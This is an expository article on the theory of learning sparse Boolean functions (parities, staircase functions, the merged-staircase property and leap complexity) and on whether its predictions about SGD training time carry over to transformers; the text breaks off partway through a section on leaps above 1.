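# Sparse parity, staircase functions and leap complexity as predictions of what transformers can learn

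## Functions of a few hidden bits, and why training may not find them

A sparse function takes many input bits, but its value depends on only a few of them. A neural network is trained on such a function by giving it random bit strings with the right answers attached and adjusting it until its own answers match. The network learns some sparse functions quickly, but on others that depend on exactly as many bits, it stays at chance level for a very long time. *The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) began a line of theory for telling the two apart in advance. This theory of staircase functions and leap complexity uses only a function's formula to predict how many examples training will need and where progress will stall. Its proofs cover fully connected networks, the simplest kind. It is less settled whether the predictions carry over to transformers, the architecture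 behind today's language models.

### Bits, parities and the Fourier expansion

An input $x$ is a string of $d$ bits, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its label $y$ depends on only $k$ of the $d$ positions, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. These $k$ positions are called the support of the function and are not given to the learner.

The standard hard case is parity. With each bit written as +1 or −1, the parity of a set of bits is their product, which is +1 if an even number of them are −1 and −1 otherwise. This is the XOR of the bits, which becomes multiplication in ±1 notation. Flipping any one relevant bit flips the label, whatever the other bits are.

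Parities also serve as building blocks, because every function of bits is a weighted sum of them. Take the majority vote of three bits:

$$\mathrm{MAJ}(x_1,x_2,x_3) = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_1x_2x_3}{2}.$$

If all three bits are +1, this formula gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and if one of them is −1, it gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which matches the majority in both cases. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2012) gives a method for finding such a polynomial for any function. The method constructs a polynomial for each possible input that equals the function's value at that input and zero at all others, then adds these polynomials and simplifies. A bit times itself is 1, so the squares disappear, leaving a weighted sum of products of distinct bits, which are parities. There are $2^d$ parities, and the functions on $d$ bits form a space of $2^d$ dimensions, so each function has exactly one such sum.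 This sum is called its Fourier expansion, and the weights are its Fourier coefficients. Majority has coefficient 1/2 on each single bit, −1/2 on the product of all three, and 0 on every pair. Its degree, the size of the largest parity with a non-zero coefficient, is three.

### A near miss has zero correlation

The correlation $\mathbb{E}[g(x)\,y]$ measures how well a guess $g$ matches the label $y$. It is the average of their product over random inputs, and equals 1 if the two always agree and 0 if they agree half the time.

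Suppose the label is $x_1x_2x_3$ and the guess is $x_1x_2x_4$, which has two of the three bits right. The shared bits cancel in the product of the label and the guess, leaving $x_3x_4$. This is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, so the correlation is zero and the guess is right 50% of the time. A guess with no correct bits scores the same, and so does $x_1x_2$, which only leaves one bit out. In general, the product of two different parities is the parity of the bits that belong to one and not the other. Any parity of at least one bit averages to zero, so different parities are orthogonal. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) points out that a learner who tests one support after another therefore can't tell from a wrong guess's score which of its bits are correct, or even how many.

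Because of the same cancellation, the correlation of any function with a parity equals that parity's coefficient in the function's Fourier expansion.

### What the data allow, and what averages allow

A few examples contain enough information to identify the support. With $d = 100$ and $k = 4$ there are 3,921,225 possible supports. A wrong candidate agrees with the label on a random example half the time, so each new example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates. About 22 halvings reduce 3.9 million to one, and after 40 examples the expected number of surviving wrong candidates is about $4 \times 10^{-6}$. For general $d$ and $k$, the number of examples needed grows only like $k \log d$. The search is computationally hard because the obvious method checks every candidate, and there are roughly $d^k$ of them.

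One large family of methods, the statistical query learners, cannot avoid the search, and the proof needs no unproven assumptions. A statistical query learner never handles individual examples. It requests averages over the whole distribution and receives approximate answers. In *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman give as a typical query the probability that a random example has a positive label and a first bit equal to 1. Each query has a tolerance $\tau$, and the answer may be off by up to $\tau$. About $1/\tau^2$ random examples suffice to produce such an answer. In a correlational query, which is narrower, the learner picks a function $h$ of the input alone and receives $\mathbb{E}[h(x)\,y]$ to within $\tau$.

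Parities defeat such a learner because each query may rule out only a small number of them. Parities are orthogonal to one another, so for any $h$ with values between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all the different parities add up to at most 1. At most $1/\tau^2$ parities can therefore have a correlation with $h$ larger than $\tau$. Zero is an acceptable answer for every other parity, so an answer of zero rules out at most $1/\tau^2$ candidates. At $\tau = 0.1$ that means 100 candidates per query, and working through 3.9 million of them takes about 39,000 queries. More generally, Barak and colleagues state that a learner that makes $T$ queries needs $T/\tau^2$ to be at least of order $d^k$. At a fixed tolerance this is exhaustive search, up to a constant factor. A finer tolerance reduces the number of queries, but each answer then requires more examples.

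Restricting the learner to correlational queries does not weaken it here. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, reproduces a proof by Bshouty and Feldman that, when labels are ±1 and the learner knows the input distribution, any statistical query splits into two correlational queries and two that do not involve the label. The proof relies on the label having only two values, so it may not apply when the target is a sum of several parities, which can take more.

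### Gaussian elimination, and what noise does to it

Gaussian elimination can still learn parities quickly. If the bits are written as 0 and 1, the label is the sum, modulo 2, of the hidden bits. Each example is then a linear equation in $d$ unknowns, where the $i$-th unknown records whether bit $i$ belongs to the support. Slightly more than $d$ random examples are usually enough to determine the solution. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) gives a count of about $md^2$ operations for $m$ equations. For $d = 100$, that is around a million operations, regardless of $k$.

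This does not contradict the lower bound, because elimination is not a statistical query method. Elimination adds individual examples together exactly, which a learner that receives only approximate averages cannot do. *On the Power of Learning from k-Wise Queries* (2017) identifies elimination as the best-known algorithm that needs more than queries about single examples.

Elimination depends heavily on clean labels. Blum and colleagues show that if random flips corrupt a quarter of the labels, a sum of $s$ labels is correct with probability $1/2 + (1/2)^{s+1}$. For a sum of 50 labels, the advantage over chance is below $10^{-15}$, and elimination routinely forms sums that long. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) studies a related problem in which each equation involves few unknowns, but its finding that plain elimination tolerates a noise rate of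 at most about $1/d$ applies to any system of equations. At higher noise rates, the known methods are slow again. The algorithm in *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* (2024) matches the best earlier running time for heavily noisy sparse parities, roughly $(d/k)^{0.8k}$, which is still exponential in $k$. Noiseless parity is therefore somewhat unusual, because algebra solves it easily even though it is hard for any method that works by averaging.

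### Gradient descent works by averaging

A neural network computes a function $f(x;\theta)$ with adjustable weights $\theta$. Training starts from random weights and a loss, most simply the average of $(f(x;\theta) - y)^2$. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. For the squared loss the gradient is

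$$2\,\mathbb{E}[f\,\nabla_\theta f] \;-\; 2\,\mathbb{E}[y\,\nabla_\theta f].$$

Only the right-hand term involves the label. It is a correlational query, meaning the average of the label times a function of the input. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022) gives this term for a network with one hidden layer, where the function is the input, rescaled and set to zero whenever the neuron is inactive.

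In practice, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the full average from a random batch of $B$ examples, with an error of about $1/\sqrt{B}$, and theorists treat this error as the tolerance $\tau$. But the query bound allows for worst-case errors, whereas sampling errors are random. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) acknowledges this gap but still uses the bound as a baseline. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, say that their query bounds do not strictly cover SGD that takes one example per step. The figure of $d^k$ is therefore a well-motivated expectation about training, but no theorem rules out every exception.

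The choice of loss matters too. In *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024) find that gradients of the squared loss are as limited as correlational queries, while gradients of some other simple losses, including the absolute error, are as powerful as statistical queries.

In online SGD every step draws fresh examples, so $t$ steps with batches of size $B$ use $tB$ examples. A parity that takes a million steps to learn therefore takes at least a million examples, even though 40 would have been enough to identify it. The alternative is to collect $N$ distinct examples and train on them repeatedly, but a network can then memorise the $N$ labels without finding the rule. Barak and colleagues saw this memorisation when they trained networks on far fewer than $d^k$ examples. Accuracy on new inputs rose suddenly,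 but only much later, a delay that researchers call grokking.

Reusing examples also weakens the argument from correlational queries. After one step on an example, the weights depend on its label. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) explains that a second step on the same example passes this dependence through the network's nonlinearity, so the update can depend on, for example, the square of the label. This particular effect doesn't help with a plain parity, because the square of ±1 is always 1, but it can help when labels take more values.

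### What a transformer can express and what training finds

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and single bits here. It turns each token into a vector of numbers and adds a positional embedding, a vector that marks the token's place in the sequence. Without it, bit 3 and bit 40 would be interchangeable. An attention head then averages the vectors across positions, using weights that sum to one and depend on the vectors themselves. Several heads usually run in parallel. Next, a feed-forward layer, a small fully connected network, transforms the result at each position separately. Large models stack many rounds of attention and feed-forward layers before producing a prediction.

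A transformer can represent a sparse parity with just one attention head and a feed-forward layer. The head puts weight $1/k$ on each of the $k$ hidden positions and almost none elsewhere, so it averages the hidden bits. If $m$ of them are −1, the average is $(k - 2m)/k$. The feed-forward layer then only has to map the $k + 1$ possible values to alternating signs. A fully connected network can also represent the parity with just one hidden layer of $k$ neurons.

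The network is large enough for suitable weights to exist, but training has to reach them from a random start, when nothing in the network favours the right $k$ positions over any others. Whether it can do so depends on how freely one may design the network. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) cites earlier results showing that, if the only constraint is a reasonable size, a network can be wired so that SGD on it emulates essentially any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination. Nobody builds networks that way, and the theory of staircases covers only "regular" networks, with standard layers and ordinary random starting weights.

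### Two functions of the same four bits

For such networks, the 2023 paper by Abbe and colleagues opens with a pair of targets. Write $z_1, \dots, z_4$ for the four hidden bits among the $d$:

$$z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_1z_2z_3z_4.$$

The two functions have the same support and degree, and they require similar amounts of data. At $d = 100$ there are about 94 million possible staircases of the left-hand form, because the order of the bits matters, and 3.9 million parities. Singling out one staircase therefore takes fewer than five more halvings of the set of candidates than singling out one parity. Kernel methods, which fit a weighted sum of features fixed in advance, need on the order of $d^4$ examples for either function, because the number they need depends on the degree.

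A learner can find the staircase's hidden bits one at a time by measuring correlations with the label. The Fourier coefficient of $z_1$ is 1, so if the learner tests all 100 single bits, only $z_1$ will correlate with the label. It can then test the products of $z_1$ with each of the other 99 bits, and only $z_1z_2$ will correlate. Two more rounds find $z_3$ and $z_4$, for a total of 394 tests. For the lone parity, every single bit, pair and triple has zero correlation with the label, so the learner has to search among the 3.9 million sets of four.

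The two functions appear to separate in the same way when regular networks are trained. For the three-bit pair, the 2022 paper by Abbe and colleagues proves that a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough for the staircase but not for the lone product, on networks with one hidden layer in a particular limit of large width. For four bits, the 2023 paper puts the staircase at about $d$ steps of online SGD and the lone parity at about $d^3$, ignoring logarithmic factors, although the $d^3$ is a conjecture for inputs made of bits. At $d = 100$, that is a hundred steps against a million, give or take constants. Training can pick up the staircase one new bit at a time, but it has to pick up all four bits of the lone parity at once. In the theory, the size of the largest such jump is called the leap. The lone parity is also the last term of the staircase, so a network that has fitted the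 staircase has also fitted $z_1z_2z_3z_4$, in a small fraction of the steps it would take to learn that product alone.

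## Staircases, leap and the predictions they make

The four-bit staircase belongs to a family that the 2021 paper by Abbe and colleagues defines for any number of bits:

$$f(z) = z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + \dots + z_1z_2\cdots z_k.$$

Each term of a staircase function multiplies the previous term by one new bit. Abbe and colleagues used 30 input bits, ten of them relevant, and trained the same five-layer network twice with the same settings, once on the ten-bit staircase and once on its last term alone, which is a ten-bit parity. The network fitted the staircase almost perfectly but made no progress on the parity. Because a staircase has a very particular structure, two later papers work out how much of that structure a target function can lose and still be learned, and how much training time each loss adds.

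### From staircases to leap

The 2021 paper's own generalisation is the staircase property. A function has this property if every parity of two or more bits with a non-zero Fourier coefficient contains at least one bit whose removal leaves another parity with a non-zero coefficient. The formal version also requires the non-zero coefficients to lie between $1/M$ and $M$ for a chosen $M$, so that none is too small to detect. The property is stricter than it needs to be. The function $z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_2z_3$ lacks it because neither $z_2$ nor $z_3$ appears as a term by itself, but a learner that has fitted $z_1z_2$ already uses $z_2$, so only $z_3$ is new.

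The merged-staircase property, from the 2022 paper by Abbe and colleagues, fixes this by pooling all the bits found so far. Write $S_1, \dots, S_m$ for the supports of the terms with non-zero coefficients. A function has the property if its terms can go in an order where

$$|S_i \setminus (S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_{i-1})| \le 1 \quad\text{for every } i,$$

which means that no term contains more than one bit that is absent from all the terms before it. Now $z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_2z_3$ qualifies, and so does $z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_4 + z_1z_2z_3z_4$, which skips the pairs and triples altogether. On the other hand, $z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_3z_4$ does not qualify, because $z_3$ and $z_4$ arrive together.

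The leap, from the 2023 paper by Abbe and colleagues, replaces the pass mark of 1 with a score:

$$L = \min_{\text{orderings}}\ \max_{i}\ |S_i \setminus (S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_{i-1})|.$$

The leap is the largest number of new bits that any one term brings in, under the order of terms that makes this number smallest. Choosing at each stage the remaining term that needs the fewest new bits gives such an order without trying them all, because finding more bits never increases the number of new bits a later term needs. Functions with the merged-staircase property are exactly those with a leap of at most 1.

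| Function of the hidden bits | Best order of terms | New bits at each step | Leap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase $z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | as written | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Parity of $k$ bits | one term only | $k$ | $k$ |
| Majority of three | $z_1$, $z_2$, $z_3$, then $z_1z_2z_3$ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| AND of $k$ bits | the $k$ single bits, then all their products | 1, …, 1, then 0, …, 0 | 1 |
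| $z_1 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_2z_3z_4z_5z_6z_7$ | as written | 1, 2, 4 | 4 |

The AND of $k$ bits equals 1 if all of them are +1 and 0 otherwise, so it is the product of the factors $(1+z_i)/2$. Expanding the product gives the parity of every subset of the $k$ bits, each with coefficient $2^{-k}$. These include all the single bits, and once a learner has found those, the larger parities involve no new bits. AND therefore has the same degree as the $k$-bit parity but the smallest possible leap.

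In the last row, the third term has six bits, but the second term has already introduced $z_2$ and $z_3$, so the third adds only four new bits. Putting the six-bit term directly after $z_1$ would be worse, because it would add six new bits at once.

These definitions assume that the number of relevant bits stays small while $d$ grows. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) gives an example of what goes wrong when it doesn't. Take all $d$ single bits as terms and add one parity of $d/2$ of them. The single bits already cover the whole input, so the parity adds no new bits and the leap is 1. But the learner still has to work out which half of the input the parity multiplies. At $d = 100$ there are about $10^{29}$ possibilities, and knowing the single bits doesn't narrow them down. With four relevant bits there are only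 16 subsets to sort out, so the theory treats the search as a constant factor. It also treats the rarity of positive examples in AND as a constant factor. With $k = 10$, the output is 1 on one input in 1,024, so a learner has to see thousands of examples before it has more than a few positive ones.

### Why new bits cost time

The cost of a leap comes from the size of the gradient at the start of training. A neuron computes $\sigma(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d)$, where $\sigma$ is a fixed curved function and the weights $w_i$ begin at random values of size about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Apart from a constant factor, the part of the gradient for $w_i$ that involves the label is

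$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\;\sigma'(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d)\;x_i\,\big],$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of $\sigma$.

If the label is a parity of $k$ bits and $x_i$ is one of them, $x_i$ cancels in the product $y\,x_i$, leaving the parity of the other $k-1$ bits. The expectation is then the correlation between $\sigma'$ and this smaller parity. In the power series of $\sigma'$, the product of those $k-1$ bits first appears in the term of degree $k-1$, multiplied by their $k-1$ weights. Each weight is about $1/\sqrt d$, so the gradient is of order $d^{-(k-1)/2}$. If $x_i$ is irrelevant, multiplying by it adds a bit to the parity, and the same reasoning gives a gradient of order $d^{-(k+1)/2}$.

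At $d = 100$, a four-bit parity therefore pushes the relevant weights with a strength of about 0.001 and the irrelevant ones with about 0.00001. For a single-bit term, the strengths are 1 and 0.01. So even for a parity, the gradient favours the right bits from the beginning by a factor of $d$. Unlike a near-miss parity, a random neuron is slightly correlated with every parity, including the right one.

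SGD updates on individual examples rather than on the expectation. Each example contributes a number of order 1 with an almost random sign, so an average of 0.001 only becomes distinguishable from the noise after about a million examples, which is $d^3$. The 2023 paper by Abbe and colleagues uses this to roughly estimate the training time for Gaussian inputs, which make the algebra simpler. Let $\alpha$ be the size of the relevant weights and $\eta$ the size of each training step. Two conditions have to hold.

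- After $t$ steps the noise has moved a weight by about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. This has to stay below the starting size $1/\sqrt d$, or it swamps the small head start of the relevant weights.
- The steady push adds about $\eta\,\alpha^{k-1}$ per step. Taking $\alpha$ from $1/\sqrt d$ up to order 1 at that rate requires $\eta t$ to reach about $d^{k/2-1}$ when $k$ is at least 3.

Together these two conditions give $t \approx d^{k-1}$, with steps of size about $d^{-k/2}$. For $k = 4$ and $d = 100$, that means a million steps of size 0.0001. With a single bit, the push does not depend on $\alpha$, and the same conditions give $t \approx d$. With two bits, the growth is exponential, which adds only logarithmic factors to $d$, so leaps of 1 and 2 have the same exponent.

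The calculation also explains why the loss hardly moves for most of the wait and then drops steeply. The gradient on each relevant weight grows with the other relevant weights, so the weights grow very slowly at first and then very fast. For the four-bit parity at $d = 100$, they start at 0.10, reach only 0.14 halfway through the wait, and are at about 0.32 after nine tenths of it.

Now suppose the network has already learned $z_1$ and $z_2$ from earlier terms. Their weights are of order 1, so they no longer shrink the product. The gradient on $z_3$'s weight from the term $z_1z_2z_3z_4$ is about $1 \times 1 \times 0.1 = 0.1$, compared with 0.001 at the start, and about a hundred examples are enough to detect it. In general, a term with $r$ bits still to find behaves like a parity of $r$ bits learned from scratch, whatever its full degree.

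*Learning latent low-dimensional functions with neural networks* (Misiakiewicz, 2023) shows the same effect in two lines by letting $d$ go to infinity, so that the starting weights shrink to zero. For the target $z_1z_2$, the weights on $z_1$ and $z_2$ each grow at a rate proportional to the other. Both start at zero, so neither moves. Such a point, where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall, is called a saddle. If the target is $z_1 + z_1z_2$, the extra term moves the weight on $z_1$ away from zero, and that weight then moves the weight on $z_2$.

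A tiny extra term may not help much, however, even if it lowers the leap. Adding $0.0001\,(z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_4)$ to a four-bit parity lowers the leap from 4 to 1. At $d = 100$ the new terms push the weights with a strength of 0.0001, a tenth of what the parity already supplies, so they should make little difference. Their push becomes the stronger one only beyond roughly $d = 460$. The leap depends on which coefficients are exactly zero, and it describes the behaviour at large $d$. Misiakiewicz also notes that a function with randomly drawn coefficients almost surely has leap 1, since none of its single-bit coefficients will be exactly zero. A large leap requires some coefficients to be exactly zero, as they are in a parity by construction.

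### The leap conjecture

The conjecture in the 2023 paper by Abbe and colleagues concerns a fully connected network of polynomial size. Its random starting weights favour no direction, and it trains by online SGD on the squared loss. The inputs are uniform random bits or independent Gaussian numbers, and the number of relevant ones stays fixed as $d$ grows. For all but a measure-zero set of coefficients, the network then reaches a small error if and only if the number of steps is at least of order

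$$t \approx d^{\max(L-1,\,1)},$$

up to logarithmic factors and a factor polynomial in one over the target error. Each step also has to update $d$ weights per neuron, so the total computing time is about $d^{\max(L,2)}$. Only parts of the conjecture have proofs, and most of those modify the training procedure.

| Leap | Example | Steps at $d=100$ | Total time at $d=100$ | Steps when $d$ doubles |
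|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3$ | $10^2$ | $10^4$ | × 2 |
| 2 | $z_1 + z_1z_2z_3$ | $10^2$ | $10^4$ | × 2 |
| 3 | $z_1z_2z_3$ | $10^4$ | $10^6$ | × 4 |
| 4 | $z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | $10^6$ | $10^8$ | × 8 |
| 5 | $z_1 + z_1z_2\cdots z_6$ | $10^8$ | $10^{10}$ | × 16 |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms, so the step counts could easily be off by a factor of a hundred. The last column is more reliable because constants cancel in a comparison of the same network trained at two values of $d$.

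The measure-zero clause means that, for a given list of terms, randomly drawn coefficients would almost never be exceptional. The 2022 paper by Abbe and colleagues gives an example of an exception, $z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_1z_2z_3$, which has leap 1. Swapping any two of its bits leaves the function unchanged, so in the limit of large $d$ the three weights in each neuron stay equal to one another. Equal weights could in principle represent this function, but in the paper's simulation the error never reached zero. Changing two of the coefficients from 1 to 0.99 and 1.01 made the weights diverge, and the network then learned the function.

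Majority of three has the same symmetry, so the guarantee for leap 1 doesn't apply to it. The symmetry is probably harmless here, since a neuron that adds the three bits with equal weights and applies a steep threshold computes the majority. But functions in a measure-zero set can still be common in practice. People tend to write down functions with equal coefficients, and the 2022 paper remarks that symmetric targets arise naturally in applications.

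The conjectured exponent has also changed. In 2022 the same three authors guessed $d^{L/2}$ for leaps above 2, which gives $d^2$ at leap 4, where the later conjecture gives $d^3$. In 2023 they kept the smaller exponent for repeated training on a fixed set of examples, conjecturing that the best achievable number of distinct examples is $N \approx d^{\max(L/2,\,1)}$. For leap 4 at $d = 100$, that is ten thousand examples, compared with a million for online SGD. An experiment that reuses its data could therefore find a smaller exponent in its sample count without contradicting the conjecture about online training.

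Abbe and colleagues expect training time to scale the same way in other architectures, as long as the starting weights are regular enough to rule out networks built to imitate some other algorithm. They give no argument specific to attention, so experiments are needed to test whether transformers scale this way.

### Four testable predictions

The first prediction is that if the target stays the same and only irrelevant bits are added, the number of training steps grows as $d^{\max(L-1,1)}$, whatever the degree of the target. Misiakiewicz gives the number of steps needed to reach a test error of 0.05 as order $d$ for the three-bit staircase and order $d^2$ for the product of the same three bits, as the conjecture predicts.

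A proper test of the conjecture needs several values of $d$. In a 2022 paper, Abbe and colleagues took a four-bit staircase at $d = 100$ and removed one or two of its middle terms, which raises the leap to 2 or 3. Training escaped its plateau after about $d^2$ examples for leap 2 and $d^{2.7}$ for leap 3, while the conjecture predicts $d$ and $d^2$. But the observed counts, roughly 10,000 and 250,000, are also $100\,d$ and $25\,d^2$, and one value of $d$ is not enough to distinguish a large constant from a larger exponent. The runs do support the weaker claim that a larger leap takes longer to learn.

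It also matters whether the experimenter times how long the network takes to find the support or how long it takes to reach a low error. The leap is about finding the support, and the time to reach a low error also includes any delay in fitting the function on that support. For the leap-1 target $z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3$ with Gaussian inputs, the 2023 paper reports that a network with one hidden layer found the right inputs quickly but then had difficulty fitting the terms. A five-layer network found a better fit, and sooner.

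The second prediction concerns the order in which the network learns the terms. A term should wait until earlier ones have supplied enough of its bits. In a staircase this is the same as going from low degree to high, and that is the order Abbe and colleagues saw in 2021 when they tracked the Fourier coefficients of their network's output during training. An observation like this can't separate the leap theory from the simpler idea that networks learn low-degree terms first. A better target for that purpose would be

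$$z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4 + z_5z_6z_7.$$

If degree determines the learning order, $z_5z_6z_7$ should come before the four-bit term. If leap determines it, $z_5z_6z_7$ should come last, after about $d^2$ steps, because its three bits appear in no other term, while the four-bit term should need only about $d$ steps.

The third prediction gives the length of each plateau. If the next term has $r$ bits still to find, the wait should be about $d^{\max(r-1,1)}$ steps, regardless of how many bits the term has in total. The 2023 paper by Abbe and colleagues illustrates this with the target

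$$z_1 + z_1z_2\cdots z_5 + z_1z_2\cdots z_9 + z_1z_2\cdots z_{14}$$

at $d = 100$. They trained a network with 300 neurons in one hidden layer, updating both layers together, with ordinary online SGD and a constant step size. The test error came down in four drops separated by plateaus:

| Term | New bits | Predicted steps | Steps in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 1 | $d$ | roughly $d$ |
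| $z_1\cdots z_5$ | 4 | $d^3$ | roughly $d^3$ |
| $z_1\cdots z_9$ | 4 | $d^3$ | roughly $d^3$ |
| $z_1\cdots z_{14}$ | 5 | $d^4$ | roughly $d^4$ |

The five-bit and nine-bit terms took similar times, although the nine-bit term has almost twice the degree. By the same formula, the fourteen-bit parity alone would take $d^{13} = 10^{26}$ steps, which is too many to run. The experiment covers one target at one value of $d$, so the match is in orders of magnitude. The paper also trained a five-layer network on $z_1 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2\cdots z_6$ at $d$ = 50, 100, 200 and 400, and the plateaus became more distinct as $d$ grew.

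The leap says nothing about the constant in front of $d^{r-1}$, so it can't say at which step a drop will come. Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, have made some progress on this for short staircases. Their inputs are Gaussian numbers with unequal variances, and they replace the whole network with a few variables, one $a_i$ for each relevant input and one $b$ for each term. Each term contributes

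$$\tfrac12\,\big(v - c\,b\,\textstyle\prod_i a_i\big)^2$$

to the loss, where $v$ is the term's coefficient in the target and $c$ is a constant that depends on the input variances and the activation function. The $a_i$ multiply one another, so each grows slowly while the others are small, much as in the calculation for parities. For staircases of one, two and three terms, the predicted loss falls in as many steps as there are terms, and the losses of real networks with one hidden layer roughly follow, with the drops at roughly the predicted times. The fit gets worse for targets on which individual neurons specialise strongly, because the simplified model has no separate neurons. These staircases all have leap 1, so a visible plateau is not by itself a sign of a large leap. The leap shows in how fast the plateau lengthens as $d$ grows.

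The fourth prediction is the least intuitive. Adding an easier term to the target should speed up the learning of a hard one, provided that the two share bits. The 2023 paper by Abbe and colleagues compares a lone parity of an even number of bits with the same parity plus the product of its first half, and with the full staircase. For six bits at $d = 100$, the conjectured numbers of steps are:

| Target | Leap | Steps |
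|---|---|---|
| $z_1z_2z_3z_4z_5z_6$ | 6 | $d^5 = 10^{10}$ |
| $z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4z_5z_6$ | 3 | $d^2 = 10^4$ |
| full six-bit staircase | 1 | $d = 10^2$ |

A kernel method needs on the order of $d^6$ examples to learn each of the three targets. The second target gives the network strictly more to learn than the first, but the network should still learn it a million times faster.

An easier term should speed up learning of the parity only if they share bits, so a term with no shared bits can serve as a control. Suppose we add $z_7z_8z_9$ to the six-bit parity. This term is the same size as $z_1z_2z_3$, and the network should learn it after about $d^2$ steps. But the network would still have to find all six bits of the parity, which should take $d^5$ steps as before. If $z_7z_8z_9$ helped as much as $z_1z_2z_3$ does, the speed-up would have to come from something other than the leap.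 A term that shares only some of its bits with the parity should help less than $z_1z_2z_3$ does. With $z_1z_2z_7$, the network would have four bits of the parity left to find, which should take $d^3$ steps.

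## What has been proved for fully connected networks

For leap 1, Abbe and colleagues worked out in 2022 almost exactly which functions of bits a network with one hidden layer can learn from a number of examples proportional to $d$. For larger leaps, their 2023 proof covers Gaussian inputs, a few families of targets and a modified form of SGD. Ordinary transformer training violates the conditions of both proofs in several ways, and some of these differences can greatly lower the exponent of $d$.

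### The merged-staircase theorem

The theorem in the 2022 paper by Abbe and colleagues concerns networks of the form

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x),$$

with $M$ hidden neurons. The factor $1/M$ is the mean-field scaling. It makes each neuron's share of the output tiny, so a differential equation can describe how the whole population of neurons moves. Training minimises the squared loss with small steps and fresh examples throughout. The weights $w_j$ start at independent random values of size about $1/\sqrt d$, symmetric around zero, and $\sigma$ is smooth and bounded. Under these conditions:

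- If the target lacks the merged-staircase property, the error stays above a fixed positive constant as long as the number of examples is only proportional to $d$, whatever the step sizes and regularisation.
- If the target's terms have the property, then for almost every choice of their coefficients, $C\,d$ examples bring the error below any chosen $\varepsilon$ with probability at least 9/10. The constant $C$ depends on the target and on $\varepsilon$, but not on $d$.

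The proof lets $d$ grow while $k$ stays fixed. The starting weights on the $k$ relevant bits then shrink to zero, and the many irrelevant bits combine into a single Gaussian noise term in each neuron. This leaves a system of $k+2$ numbers per neuron that doesn't depend on $d$ and starts with every relevant weight at exactly zero. If the remaining terms introduce some bits only together, like the two bits of $z_1z_2$, the weights on those bits stay stuck at a saddle. The network misses every term that contains such bits, so its error can't fall below the sum of those terms' squared coefficients. For $z_1 + z_1z_2z_3$ this floor is 1, half the error of always answering zero. A real network has a finite $d$ and starts slightly off zero, so it eventually escapes the saddle, but only after a number of steps that grows faster than $d$.

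The positive half of the theorem needs more assumptions. Training adjusts the first layer with the output weights frozen, then the output weights with the first layer frozen. The activation is a polynomial of degree $2^{8k}$, about 17 million for three relevant bits, although Abbe and colleagues extend the result to most smooth activations with a technical proviso. For plain staircases, there are no exceptional coefficients, and any sufficiently smooth activation works if its value and first $k$ derivatives at zero are all non-zero. The theorem describes how the number of examples grows with $d$, but it can't be used to calculate how many to collect in practice, because the proof lets the constant $C$ grow doubly exponentially in $k$.

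### A leap-1 function that the network cannot learn

The theorem has to leave out some coefficients, as this target shows:

$$z_1 + z_2 + z_1z_3 + z_2z_4.$$

Each term brings in one new bit, so the function has the merged-staircase property. It also stays the same if we swap $z_1$ with $z_2$ and $z_3$ with $z_4$ at the same time. In the limit of large $d$, every neuron starts with zero weight on all four bits and nothing breaks this symmetry. Each neuron therefore keeps equal weights on $z_1$ and $z_2$, and equal weights on $z_3$ and $z_4$.

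Swapping only $z_1$ and $z_2$ doesn't change the output of such a network, so the network must give $z_1z_3$ and $z_2z_3$ the same coefficient. In the target, their coefficients are 1 and 0. The same goes for $z_1z_4$ and $z_2z_4$. The error is smallest when all four products have a coefficient of 1/2, which leaves a squared error of $4 \times (1/2)^2 = 1$, out of a total of 4.

This failure is proved, whereas the failure on $z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_1z_2z_3$ is supported only by a simulation. Symmetry alone doesn't prevent learning, since the network learns $z_1 + z_2$. Abbe and colleagues don't work out exactly which functions belong to the measure-zero set of exceptions. At finite $d$, the random starting weights break the symmetry slightly, so a real network may get past the obstacle if it trains for more than order $d$ steps.

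### Leaps above 1

The mean-field approximation breaks down beyond order $d$ steps, so the 2023 paper by Abbe and colleagues analyses SGD on a finite network directly. The analysis comes with four restrictions:

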